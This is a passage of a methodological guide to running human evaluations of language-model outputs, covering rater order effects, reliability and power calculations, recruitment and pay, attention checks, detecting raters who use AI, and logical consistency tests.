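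The remedy is to shuffle the items separately for each rater, so that the errors differ between raters and averaging can reduce them. Mathur and colleagues did not expect these effects to change the ranking of systems much if the systems appeared in random order. But the scores of individual translations would still be biased, which matters to anyone using them as training data.

For the most reliable workers, the influence of the previous score fell by about two thirds between the first and last third of a batch, perhaps because they were still learning to use the scale at first. A few practice items at the start, excluded from the results, should therefore help. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), another study of translation, shuffled its documents and let raters go back and change earlier answers.

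With few systems, a fixed plan can balance the order of responses more evenly than shuffling. Aledhari and colleagues used a Latin square, a set of orders in which each system appears once in each position. For four systems, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB form a Latin square in which each system also comes directly after every other system exactly once.

Raters also label differently as a session goes on. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 people who worked through batches of 50 tweets. The raters called the last tweet in a batch hateful 2.8 percentage points less often than the first, and offensive 4.5 points less often. The researchers suspect fatigue or boredom, but they could not test the cause because everyone with the same batch saw the tweets in the same order.

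Rating quality can deteriorate much more in longer projects. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over ten weeks. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart.

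Abdulmumin and colleagues consider that time gap the best predictor of disagreement. But the gaps were longest in the later batches, when coursework deadlines were approaching, so their effect is hard to separate from that of fatigue. Agreement of 0.98 might also mean that the students were working side by side. Whichever explanation is right, short sessions over a limited period are a reasonable precaution. Each system's responses should also be spread over the whole period, so that no system is rated mostly by tired raters.

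### How many raters each response needs

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, which researchers can estimate from the correlation between two raters' scores for the same responses. If r is 0.3, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.9/1.6 = 0.56. Five raters raise it to 0.68, ten to 0.81 and 21 to 0.90. The median number of raters in the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed was three, so many published scores for individual responses may be quite unreliable.

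Improving the question can be cheaper than hiring more raters. If clearer wording raises r from 0.3 to 0.5, three raters give a reliability of 0.75, which would take seven with the old wording. The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, so a mistake they all share raises r instead of lowering it.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

A study that aims only to find out which of two systems people prefer needs enough judgements in total, but it doesn't need reliable scores for single responses. Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Few published studies report a power calculation, although it is short.

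Suppose raters prefer system A in 55% of comparisons, and the researchers want to distinguish this from 50%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent judgements they need is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 783

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Detecting a 60% win rate takes 194 judgements, while detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900.

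These figures assume that every judgement is independent, as if 783 people had each made one. Judgements by the same rater usually resemble one another, because someone who likes short responses will keep choosing the system that writes them. The design effect shows how many times more judgements the study needs as a result:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the study needs about 1,527 judgements. The table shows the results for other workloads.

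| Judgements per rater | Design effect | Judgements needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 783 | 783 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 940 | 188 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1,527 | 77 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 4,659 | 47 |

One person's judgements carry at most as much information as 1/ρ independent judgements, which is 20 in this example. The study therefore needs at least 40 raters, no matter how many judgements each one makes.

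Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. They used a dataset in which 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and simulated a comparison between a model that matched those people and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they kept each rater's judgements together.

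In a second dataset, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and to 1,000 on others. Treating all the ratings as independent would have hidden this increase, though part of it may come from differences between the batches' contents.

### More prompts or more raters per prompt

A study with money for 600 judgements could use 600 prompts with one rater each, or 200 prompts with three. Suppose the true difference between two systems varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each judgement adds noise that also has a standard deviation of 20 points. With N prompts and k raters per prompt, the standard error of the average difference is √(20²/N + 20²/(N × k)). That is 1.2 points for 600 prompts with one rater, 1.6 for 200 prompts with three, and 2.7 for 60 prompts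 with ten. Adding raters reduces only the noise in the judgements, while adding prompts also reduces the chance that the selected prompts favour one system.

Riley and colleagues found the same in their translation data, where one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. They used trained professional raters and warn that the result may not hold for untrained ones.

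Two simulation studies seem to suggest the opposite. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many measures, and that as many as 100 could be a better use of a fixed budget. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that adding raters is often more effective than adding items. Both studies simulated one model whose answers followed the same pattern as people's ratings and a slightly worse one, and tested how many ratings it took to tell them apart.

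The best way to divide ratings between more items and more raters per item depended on the measure. Homan and colleagues found that more raters per item helped when they measured the average distance between a model's scores and people's scores. More items helped when they counted the items on which each model came closer to people, because small changes in an average seldom change which model is closer. In *Forest vs Tree*, a test on the chatbot safety data that compared only the most common answers needed 1,000 ratings, with one per item, while a test that compared the full spread of answers needed 500, with 80 per item.

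Those 500 ratings would cover only about six conversations. That was enough in the simulation because it made the worse model worse on every item, by mixing in the same share of random answers. Real systems' strengths vary by task, and six conversations could not show that one system was better at letters and the other at code. Pandita and colleagues say they did not explore other kinds of error or check their results by collecting new ratings. Their measures are also more relevant to testing whether an LLM judge reproduces the range of human opinion than to finding out which chatbot people prefer.

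One rater per prompt is a good default for ranking systems when prompts are plentiful. Several raters per prompt are worth the money when the score of each response matters, as in training data, or when disagreement between raters is of interest. Even a study that only ranks systems needs some prompts rated by more than one person, because researchers cannot otherwise measure agreement or compare raters directly.

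If several raters judge each prompt, their judgements will also be correlated, and this adds to the design effect. If two judgements of the same prompt correlate at 0.3, having three raters on every prompt raises the design effect in the earlier example from 1.95 to 1.95 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.55, and the study needs 1,997 judgements. It needs fewer if raters share only some of the prompts. For example, 81 raters making 20 judgements each (1,620 in total) can cover 1,320 prompts once and another 100 three times, and the study still has 80% power.

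## Recruiting raters and checking that they do the work

The figure of 783 judgements for a 55% win rate is based on raters reading both responses before choosing. If a fifth of the judgements come from people who click at random, the better system wins 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 50% = 54% of comparisons, and detecting its lead takes about 1,225 judgements. Researchers who could recognise and remove the random clicks would need to collect only about 979 (783 / 0.8). Careful recruitment reduces careless work, and checks inside the task help researchers find what remains.

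### Crowd workers, contractors and experts

Researchers post short paid tasks on crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and anyone who meets a task's entry requirements can take it. Contractors, like those on Project Lily, follow a project's own instructions, and other contractors may review their work. Domain experts, such as pharmacists or lawyers, know the subject of a response but usually cost the most.

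Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, tested how well crowd workers judge answers that draw on documents found by a search engine, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They recruited 420 people on Prolific to compare 1,352 pairs of answers of about 250 words each. The workers answered seven questions about each pair, such as which answer was easier to follow and which covered more aspects of the topic. One person's judgement on one question about one pair cost about 6 cents, so five people's judgements cost about 30 cents. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same kind of judgement for less than half a cent.

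The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.19. It rose to 0.41 when the researchers dropped roughly the quarter of workers that a program called MACE rated least competent. But MACE estimates competence from the pattern of agreement among workers, so dropping those it rated lowest would have raised agreement somewhat even if they had been careful.

Paying for experts is a poor use of money when two responses barely differ, since experts did little better than crowd workers on the hardest pairs. For about a fifth of the pairs, the five crowd workers reached no majority on most of the questions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs, and their agreement averaged 0.03, against −0.07 for the crowd on all such pairs. The researchers were more willing to call a tie, which may have been the right answer.

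Hiring experts is a much better use of money when the question needs knowledge that ordinary raters lack. Gienapp and colleagues left factual correctness out of their seven questions because judging it would have meant comparing each answer closely with its sources. Suppose a pharmacist charges $90 an hour and takes four minutes to check a response, so each rating costs $6. A crowd worker who earns $13.20 an hour and takes one minute costs 22 cents, so the same money buys 27 crowd ratings. But in the earlier example of a wrong dose, the average of 25 ratings from people without medical training had an expected squared error of 1,229, compared with 100 for a single rating from an unbiased pharmacist with a noise of 10 points.

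Contractors can cost little more per hour than crowd workers. Gienapp and colleagues hired 34 freelancers on Upwork to write answers, who earned about $14.40 an hour, against $13.20 for the crowd workers who had the separate task of judging answers. But the researchers had to spend time vetting the freelancers by reading their profiles and earlier work and paying them for a trial answer. They still had to have 86 answers written again because the originals failed checks for spam or the use of writing tools.

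### Screening, training and pay

Platforms let researchers restrict a task to people with a good record. Gienapp and colleagues admitted only judges who had completed at least 500 tasks, had more than 99% of their work approved, spoke English as their main language, and lived in a country where English is an official language. The language rules are sensible for a study of English text, but a high approval rate is weaker evidence of a good rater, because researchers approve almost all submissions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the submissions in which ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer, and 99.7% of the others.

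A qualification test gives more direct evidence. Before the main task, each candidate might judge ten practice items whose answers follow from the instructions. For example, on the usefulness scale in the repaired question above, a response that does only half of what the user asked cannot score "Fully". The test should include only items like this. If it includes matters of taste, such as whether a joke is funny, the researchers will hire people who share their sense of humour.

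Training can follow the same pattern, with practice items, an explanation of each mistake and then new items without help. Gienapp and colleagues gave their writers feedback on three topics before offering them more work. Training makes raters apply the researchers' reading of the question. That is the aim when raters check whether a summary leaves anything out, but it would defeat the purpose of a study of what people like without being told what to look for.

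A pilot, a small trial run of the whole study, shows how long the items take and which instructions people misunderstand, but only if its participants resemble the eventual raters. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a study of AI use in online surveys, Xu and Malkin (2026) first ran a pilot with 88 student volunteers and told some of them to use a chatbot. The students were a poor model of online workers, who did things the students never did, such as browsing other websites during the survey.

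Researchers can use the pilot's timings to set a fair fee. Gienapp and colleagues paid $5.50 for a questionnaire of 15 pairs, which took 25 minutes on average, or 100 seconds per pair. Reading 500 words at a fast 360 words a minute takes 83 seconds, leaving 17 seconds for seven judgements. Many workers must have skimmed the answers or decided very quickly. A flat fee also rewards speed, since a worker who finished in half the average time would have earned $26.40 an hour.

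Paying raters well is fair to them, but it doesn't guarantee careful work. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, paid about $15 an hour on Prolific, and 158 of their 400 participants still failed an attention check. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in better-paid tasks. This doesn't show that higher pay causes AI use, because better-paid tasks may also be harder or more tedious in ways their adjustments didn't capture.

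### Checks inside the task

An attention check has an answer that is obvious to anyone who reads it. Juzek and Ward asked people to choose between two versions of a scientific abstract, to see whether they preferred words that chatbots overuse. Two of the 25 pairs had an instruction in the middle of the text to click the left button because the item was not real. A known-answer item looks more like the rest of the study. If the question is about accuracy, for instance, one response might name Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other Sydney.

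One check with two options is very weak, because a person clicking at random passes it half the time. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, the probability falls to

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

where 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly eight, nine and ten right, and 1,024 is the number of possible sets of answers. A careful rater who gets each check right 95% of the time reaches eight or more with a probability of 98.8%. Demanding all ten would cut the random clicker's chance to 0.1%, but it would also exclude 40% of careful raters.

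The rule is less effective against people whose attention comes and goes. A rater who reads half the items and guesses the rest gets each check right about 72.5% of the time and has a 45% chance of passing the 8-of-10 rule. Spreading the checks through the session at least lets the researcher see when the mistakes began. Ten checks also take up a fifth of the session if a rater judges only 40 real pairs, so a researcher may prefer to ask fewer people to judge more pairs each.

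Response times cost nothing to record and can help identify raters who answer too quickly. Juzek and Ward started from a published estimate that reading takes at least 225 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per character, or about 35 seconds for a pair of abstracts with 1,400 characters in total. Since people may reasonably decide before they reach the end, they discarded only judgements that took less than 40% of the minimum, which is 14 seconds for that pair. They excluded anyone who was that fast on five or more items. Gienapp and colleagues rejected any questionnaire completed in under ten minutes, which allows 20 seconds per answer, and had other workers judge the pairs.

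Slow raters can be careless too. In the study by Ji and colleagues described next, raters who failed the quality check took slightly longer on average than those who passed.

### Rating a deliberately bad system

In studies that use absolute ratings, a worker who gives everything a high score will pass the known-answer items if those items are all excellent responses. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) report in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that many crowd workers try this. They had people rate live conversations with chatbots, and checked the raters' work using a chatbot that was sure to be bad.

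Each worker on Mechanical Turk talked to six chatbots in a random order, without knowing which was which. Five were real systems and the sixth was the bad one. Workers had to send at least ten messages to each chatbot. They then rated each conversation from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting."

The bad chatbot picked a response at random from old conversations, regardless of what the worker had written. A program then damaged the response by replacing a run of words with words from another conversation. It replaced four words in a response of 9 to 15 words, for example, and a fifth of the words in a response of 30 or more. One result was "I teach meet you, sorryy elementary school."

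Ji and colleagues then kept a worker only if the worker's scores for the bad chatbot differed from their scores for the other five by a statistically significant amount, at the 5% level. Suppose a worker's 35 scores for the other five average 60 and the seven scores for the bad one average 35, with a standard deviation of 20 in both sets. The difference is 25 points and its standard error is 20 × √(1/35 + 1/7) ≈ 8.3 points. The difference is therefore about three standard errors, so they would keep the worker. If the bad chatbot averaged 50, the difference would be only 1.2 standard errors, and they would discard all of the worker's ratings.

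This method is attractive because it compares each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores. A strict worker can pass with low scores throughout. A worker who uses little of the scale can also pass, because the gap required is only about 4 points when the standard deviation of the scores is 5, compared with 17 points when it is 20. Workers don't have to agree with each other or with the researchers about which real system is best.

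Ji and colleagues ran the whole study twice, with different workers. In the first run 69.5% of 249 workers passed, and in the second 56.0% of 248. They adjusted the scores for each worker's severity and spread, and the ten real systems' average scores then correlated at 0.969 between the two runs. Pairs of workers who passed mostly agreed well about the same chatbots, while agreement between those who failed was close to random.

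The filter isn't the only reason for the high correlation of 0.969. Each system's average came from more than 500 ratings, which would cancel much of the noise from random clicking even without the filter. The systems also differed widely in quality, with average scores from about 29 to 52 in the first run, and large differences are easier to reproduce.

The test can also pass careless workers and fail attentive ones. A worker might pick a random level for each conversation and score all seven statements close to it. The bad chatbot would then come last one time in six, and its seven similar low scores could look like strong evidence that the worker was paying attention. An attentive worker who thought all the real systems were terrible might fail because they didn't score the bad chatbot clearly lower.

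This second kind of mistake may have mattered at SCI-CHAT, a 2024 workshop whose organisers used the method to rank seven chatbots. Graham, Qureshi and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat*, report that only about 17.6% of the 476 workers passed, and do not explain why. The workers, again from Mechanical Turk, may have been more careless than those in the earlier study. But several of the chatbots were small models that had to discuss questions such as the point of nostalgia, and some attentive workers may have found them nearly as bad as the deliberately bad one.

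Researchers can apply the same idea to single responses by mixing in degraded copies of real ones. The damage has to affect the quality raters are judging. Scrambled words work for a check on clarity, but a check on accuracy needs a false statement, and a check on completeness needs a missing part. The damage also has to be noticeable. Scoring a scrambled sentence lower shows only that a rater is paying some attention, while a check with a subtle flaw may exclude careful raters who disagree about how much the flaw matters. A pilot with trusted raters can show which copies nearly everyone scores lower than the original.

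### What exclusion costs

Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of their 400 participants: 11 for finishing too few items, 158 for failing the instructions hidden in the text and 18 for answering too fast. They kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. If a study with such losses pays everyone, as most should, each usable rating costs about twice as much as the researchers might have planned. At SCI-CHAT's pass rate, researchers would need to recruit almost six people for each one they keep. By contrast, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a small study in which 20 people from Prolific judged whether a chat user was human, and 16 remained after quality filtering.

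Even strict exclusion leaves some careless people in. Someone clicking at random has a one in four chance of passing both of Juzek and Ward's hidden instructions. If all 158 people who failed were clicking at random on those items, there were probably about 211 such people in total, of whom about 53 passed. The speed rule may have removed up to 18 of these, which would leave between 35 and 53 among the final 213 participants.

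The remaining participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. If 16 to 25% of them were guessing, the preference among those who were reading was about 53%, so the guessing would have had little effect on the result. Some of the people who failed may have skimmed the abstracts and still had a preference, however, and removing skimmers can bias a study of how paid raters normally choose.

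Quality checks can exclude careful raters, so researchers should decide whether to pay someone separately from whether to use their ratings. An 8-of-10 rule, for example, excludes about 12 of every 1,000 careful raters, who would lose money and have a lower approval rate if they were refused payment. Ji and colleagues, the SCI-CHAT organisers, and Xu and Malkin did not make payment depend on their quality checks.

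### How many raters use AI

A rater who pastes two responses into a chatbot and copies its choice can pass all of these checks. The study then measures the chatbot's preferences instead of a person's. This is especially harmful when researchers are testing an LLM judge against human ratings, because the judge may appear accurate just by agreeing with another language model.

Published estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk. They flagged anyone who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who had pasted text into every open question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of the participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval rates above 98%.

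Sehgal and colleagues examined chatbot conversations directly. They asked people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and had already donated their chat histories to an earlier study, for their Prolific records. The data covered 712,930 submissions by 408 people from December 2022 to February 2026. They used a language model to identify submissions where ChatGPT had answered part of the task, and checked its labels against a human's for 100 submissions. The model flagged 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over the three years.

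Most of the gap between 1% and 83.7% comes from the choice of platform. Mechanical Turk seems to have serious problems besides AI, since 40.8% of Xu and Malkin's participants there had closely related internet addresses. Some of them may have been working together or been the same person. Juzek and Ward's exclusions show that raters on Prolific can be careless too.

The two estimates for Prolific are closer than they look. Xu and Malkin's 8% is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 19%. They also flagged one of 50 people in a longer survey and none of 50 in a survey that asked people not to use AI. Over all three surveys, the rate was 5 in 150, or 3.3%.

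Differences in the tasks and definitions could explain much of the remaining gap. Every survey by Xu and Malkin asked for written answers, which are tempting to generate with a chatbot, while Sehgal and colleagues covered more than 127,000 studies of all kinds. Xu and Malkin also counted people who used AI only to fix their grammar. Sehgal and colleagues counted AI use only if it supplied or materially added to an answer. Their figure also leaves out chatbots other than ChatGPT, although 76.5% of the participants used at least one of them more than once a month. It may still be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample regularly used ChatGPT.

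Some of the more alarming figures measure whether people have ever used or seen AI, rather than how often it is used. Of the 408 people, 68% had used ChatGPT on a Prolific task at least once, which could be true even if only 1% of submissions involved it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen AI use in their data, but a researcher could say so after finding one suspicious answer among thousands.

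In Sehgal's study, 5% of the people made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of AI-assisted submissions would have been 0.4%. If each of 77 raters had an independent 1% chance of using AI, there would be a 46% chance that none of them used it. A study could still happen to recruit two or three heavy users. A researcher who sees each person only once can't easily recognise them, but a platform that combines warnings from many studies might be able to.

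Studies that collect only scores and choices are still vulnerable to AI use. In 52.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, AI helped with a rating, a choice or another answer from a limited set. Researchers paid for all 60 submissions that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly forbade AI.

### Detecting AI in written answers and in clicks

Most methods of detection rely on text, so they don't help much when the raters only click. The table compares the main checks.

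| Check | Scores and choices | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer items and degraded responses | Good against random clicking, weak against AI | Useful only when an answer can be clearly wrong |
| Minimum time | Finds very fast clicking | Finds very fast answers, but AI users may be slow |
| Record of copying and pasting | May show text leaving the page | Often shows text leaving and an answer coming back |
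| Wording and style | Nothing to read | Can raise suspicion, but not prove AI use |
| Question about AI use | Finds some honest or careless people | Finds some honest or careless people |
| Supervision or screen recording | Strong, but costly and intrusive | Strong, but costly and intrusive |

For written answers, a typing record is often the best evidence of whether the rater wrote them. Gienapp and colleagues saved their writers' text every 300 milliseconds and replayed it, looking for sudden jumps in length and for typing without any corrections. Xu and Malkin found that wording can also help. When they asked, "What's the shape of a red ball?", 80% of the people they suspected of using AI answered with "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". Neither answer proves whether a particular person used AI, and a chatbot with different instructions might write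 "round".

Unusually fast completion is a popular but probably unreliable sign of AI use. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 64% of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use named it as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sehgal and colleagues also found more AI use in submissions that took longer. A very fast answer is still a good reason to suspect carelessness.

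Only 67% of Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice question about the text, compared with 91% of the other participants, even though a chatbot should easily pass a typical attention check. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. That is plausible, but 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk and most of the other participants came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect differences between the platforms more than AI use.

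Raters who only choose between responses can use a chatbot without pasting anything back into the page. They may still copy long responses out of it, which a script can record, but they can avoid this by taking a screenshot. Switching to another browser tab is a poor indicator because people do it for many reasons, and Xu and Malkin found that it produced many false alarms and missed many suspects. Prolific's own AI detector covers only open questions. A partial remedy is to ask raters for a sentence of explanation on a few random items, so that researchers have some typing to examine. Researchers can also look for raters who agree with a particular chatbot's choices far more often than other raters do, although such a rater may simply have similar taste.

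Preventing AI use is also hard. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in response to a question about data policies. A polite request not to use AI is easy to add and may help. On Prolific, four of the 50 people who didn't see the request were suspected of using AI, compared with none of the 50 who did, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

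Requests and direct questions seem to work better on browser agents, AI programs that can open and fill in a survey by themselves. Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused to complete any version of the survey. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys. Of the 30 that asked for people's own opinions, Claude completed none and Perplexity's agent completed 7. When the survey asked whether AI had helped, the agents nearly always answered yes. Newer agents may behave differently, and a determined user could instruct one to answer falsely. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that fully automatic participants make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

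Contractors use AI too, despite closer supervision. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox (2026) that people were fired "all the time" for using AI. One had been fired after using it for "a little boost". Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The interviews can't establish what share of ratings is affected.

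According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who review contractors' work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one sign. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. These signs help little when a contractor's only output is a choice between two responses.

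### Raters who choose badly on purpose

Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox they had tried to sabotage the training by choosing responses at random or picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

One saboteur probably doesn't matter much in a large project, but deliberately choosing the worse response shifts the win rate twice as far as choosing at random. Suppose honest raters prefer system A 60% of the time. If 10% of the judgements are random, A's win rate falls to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%. If that 10% are instead the opposite of what an honest rater would choose, it falls to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. In training data, a reversed choice also trains the model to prefer a response that the rater knew to be worse.

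A saboteur who picks the worse response every time is easier to catch than a rater who clicks at random. The saboteur will get almost all of the known-answer items wrong, while the random clicker will get about half of them right. Repeated items would not catch the saboteur, who can give the same wrong answer twice.

A clever saboteur will pass obvious checks, such as an instruction to click the left button, and reverse their answers only on the real comparisons. Only checks that look like ordinary work might catch this person, such as a real response shown beside a copy with one important step missing. Researchers need to keep adding new checks, because contractors who stay on a project for months can learn to recognise the old ones and warn one another.

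## Testing whether a rater's answers are logically consistent

Known-answer items work only when researchers are sure of the right answer. They can't be sure which of two condolence letters is kinder, for example, but they can check whether a rater's answers to such questions contradict one another. There are six kinds of contradiction to look for, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Test | Contradiction | Innocent explanation |
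|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | The rater judges the same item differently the second time | The responses are nearly equal, or the rater has had a change of mind |
| Swapped sides | The rater's preference flips when left and right change places | The responses are nearly equal |
| Identical responses | The rater gives two copies of one response different scores | The scale is finer than anyone's judgement |
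| Score and choice | The rater scores A above B, then chooses B | Scoring and choosing draw attention to different qualities |
| Overall score and criteria | The rater scores A above B on every criterion but below B overall | Something that matters is missing from the criteria |
| Circular triad | The rater chooses A over B, B over C and C over A | The responses are nearly equal, or different qualities decide each choice |

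### Asking the same question twice

When researchers show a rater the same pair of responses a second time, they should swap the sides. A rater who always clicks on the left will then contradict their first answer, whereas they would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same.

Even so, a few repeats are weak evidence about any one person. Suppose a rater picks the response they truly prefer with probability p, independently each time. They give the same answer twice if they are right both times or wrong both times, which has a probability of

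p² + (1 − p)²

A good rater with p = 0.8 gives the same answer both times on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of repeated pairs, and a random clicker does so on 50%. If a study repeats ten pairs and keeps anyone who gives the same answer on at least seven, it would keep 17% of the random clickers and only 60% of the good raters. By the power formula used earlier for win rates, telling 68% from 50% would take about 59 repeated pairs per rater.

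*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, found almost exactly this rate. People compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

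The match with p = 0.8 is approximate because these raters could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change. With 75 comparisons, the true rate could be from about 57% to 78%, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. Still, paid adults judging answers to their own questions may contradict themselves in about a third of cases.

Repeats are more useful for measuring the noise in a whole study. If 77 raters each see two pairs a second time, researchers can use the 154 repeats to estimate average self-agreement to within about 7 percentage points.

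The right delay before repeating an item depends on what the researchers want to measure. After a few minutes raters may remember their first answer, and after a few days their opinion may have changed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a short delay. Eight people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again with the sides swapped, at least 12 items later. In the 24 repeats, raters gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No score changed by more than one point, whereas random clicks would fall within one point only 52% of the time. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than quality, though.

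The same study included pairs of identical responses, and the raters gave them the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removed such pairs before asking 2,976 people to rate similarity, which saved money but lost an easy check. In a study of quality, researchers can place two copies of a response far apart and compare their scores. If raters must choose between two copies side by side, neither choice is wrong, but many such choices can reveal a preference for one side.

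A consistency check on scores needs to allow for some noise. If each score contains noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, two scores for the same response will differ by 15 points or more 29% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for nearly identical exchanges that one person had scored more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. Noise of that size could explain this rate, but not the largest gaps. For example, when the message was "Hello" and the reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

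In 44 of the 136 cases, the two exchanges were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these to raters having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply, which can seem either balanced or evasive, about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This interpretation is plausible, but the classification depends largely on the subject of the exchange, and nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed.

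Contradictions are more common when responses are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare six answers to each of 50 sampled questions, with every pair shown in both orders. The verdict changed with the order in 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in 33.2% when all six came from the same model. Different students judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of position.

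### When scores contradict choices

The best-known study comparing scores with choices is *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which used Alpaca-7B, a small model now long out of date. Mechanical Turk workers scored 1,000 responses from 1 to 7. Other workers saw the same responses in 500 pairs and chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in 59.4% of pairs.

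Most of those mismatches were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a preference. The two formats gave opposite preferences in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a preference. They matched in 40.6% of pairs, not much more than the 33% or so expected if they had been unrelated.

Bansal and colleagues say the contradictions arise because people attend to different qualities when scoring responses than when choosing between them. In one example, people choosing between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring them marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Elsewhere they describe the opposite pattern, in which people gave denser responses higher scores but preferred accuracy when choosing. If the format changes what people attend to, it doesn't seem to do so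 in a consistent direction.

Noise alone could produce contradictions at this rate. Suppose two responses deserve 70 and 60 points, and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 10. The scores will then put them in the wrong order 24% of the time. If the rater also picks the better response in 80% of direct choices, the probability of a contradiction is

0.76 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.8 ≈ 34%

Bansal and colleagues found that the scores were closer together in contradictory pairs than in consistent ones, which fits this account. They also had people score both responses side by side, and in 58% of pairs these scores implied a different preference from the separate scores. They take this as further evidence that people attend to different things when they see two responses together, but noisy scores would produce much the same result.

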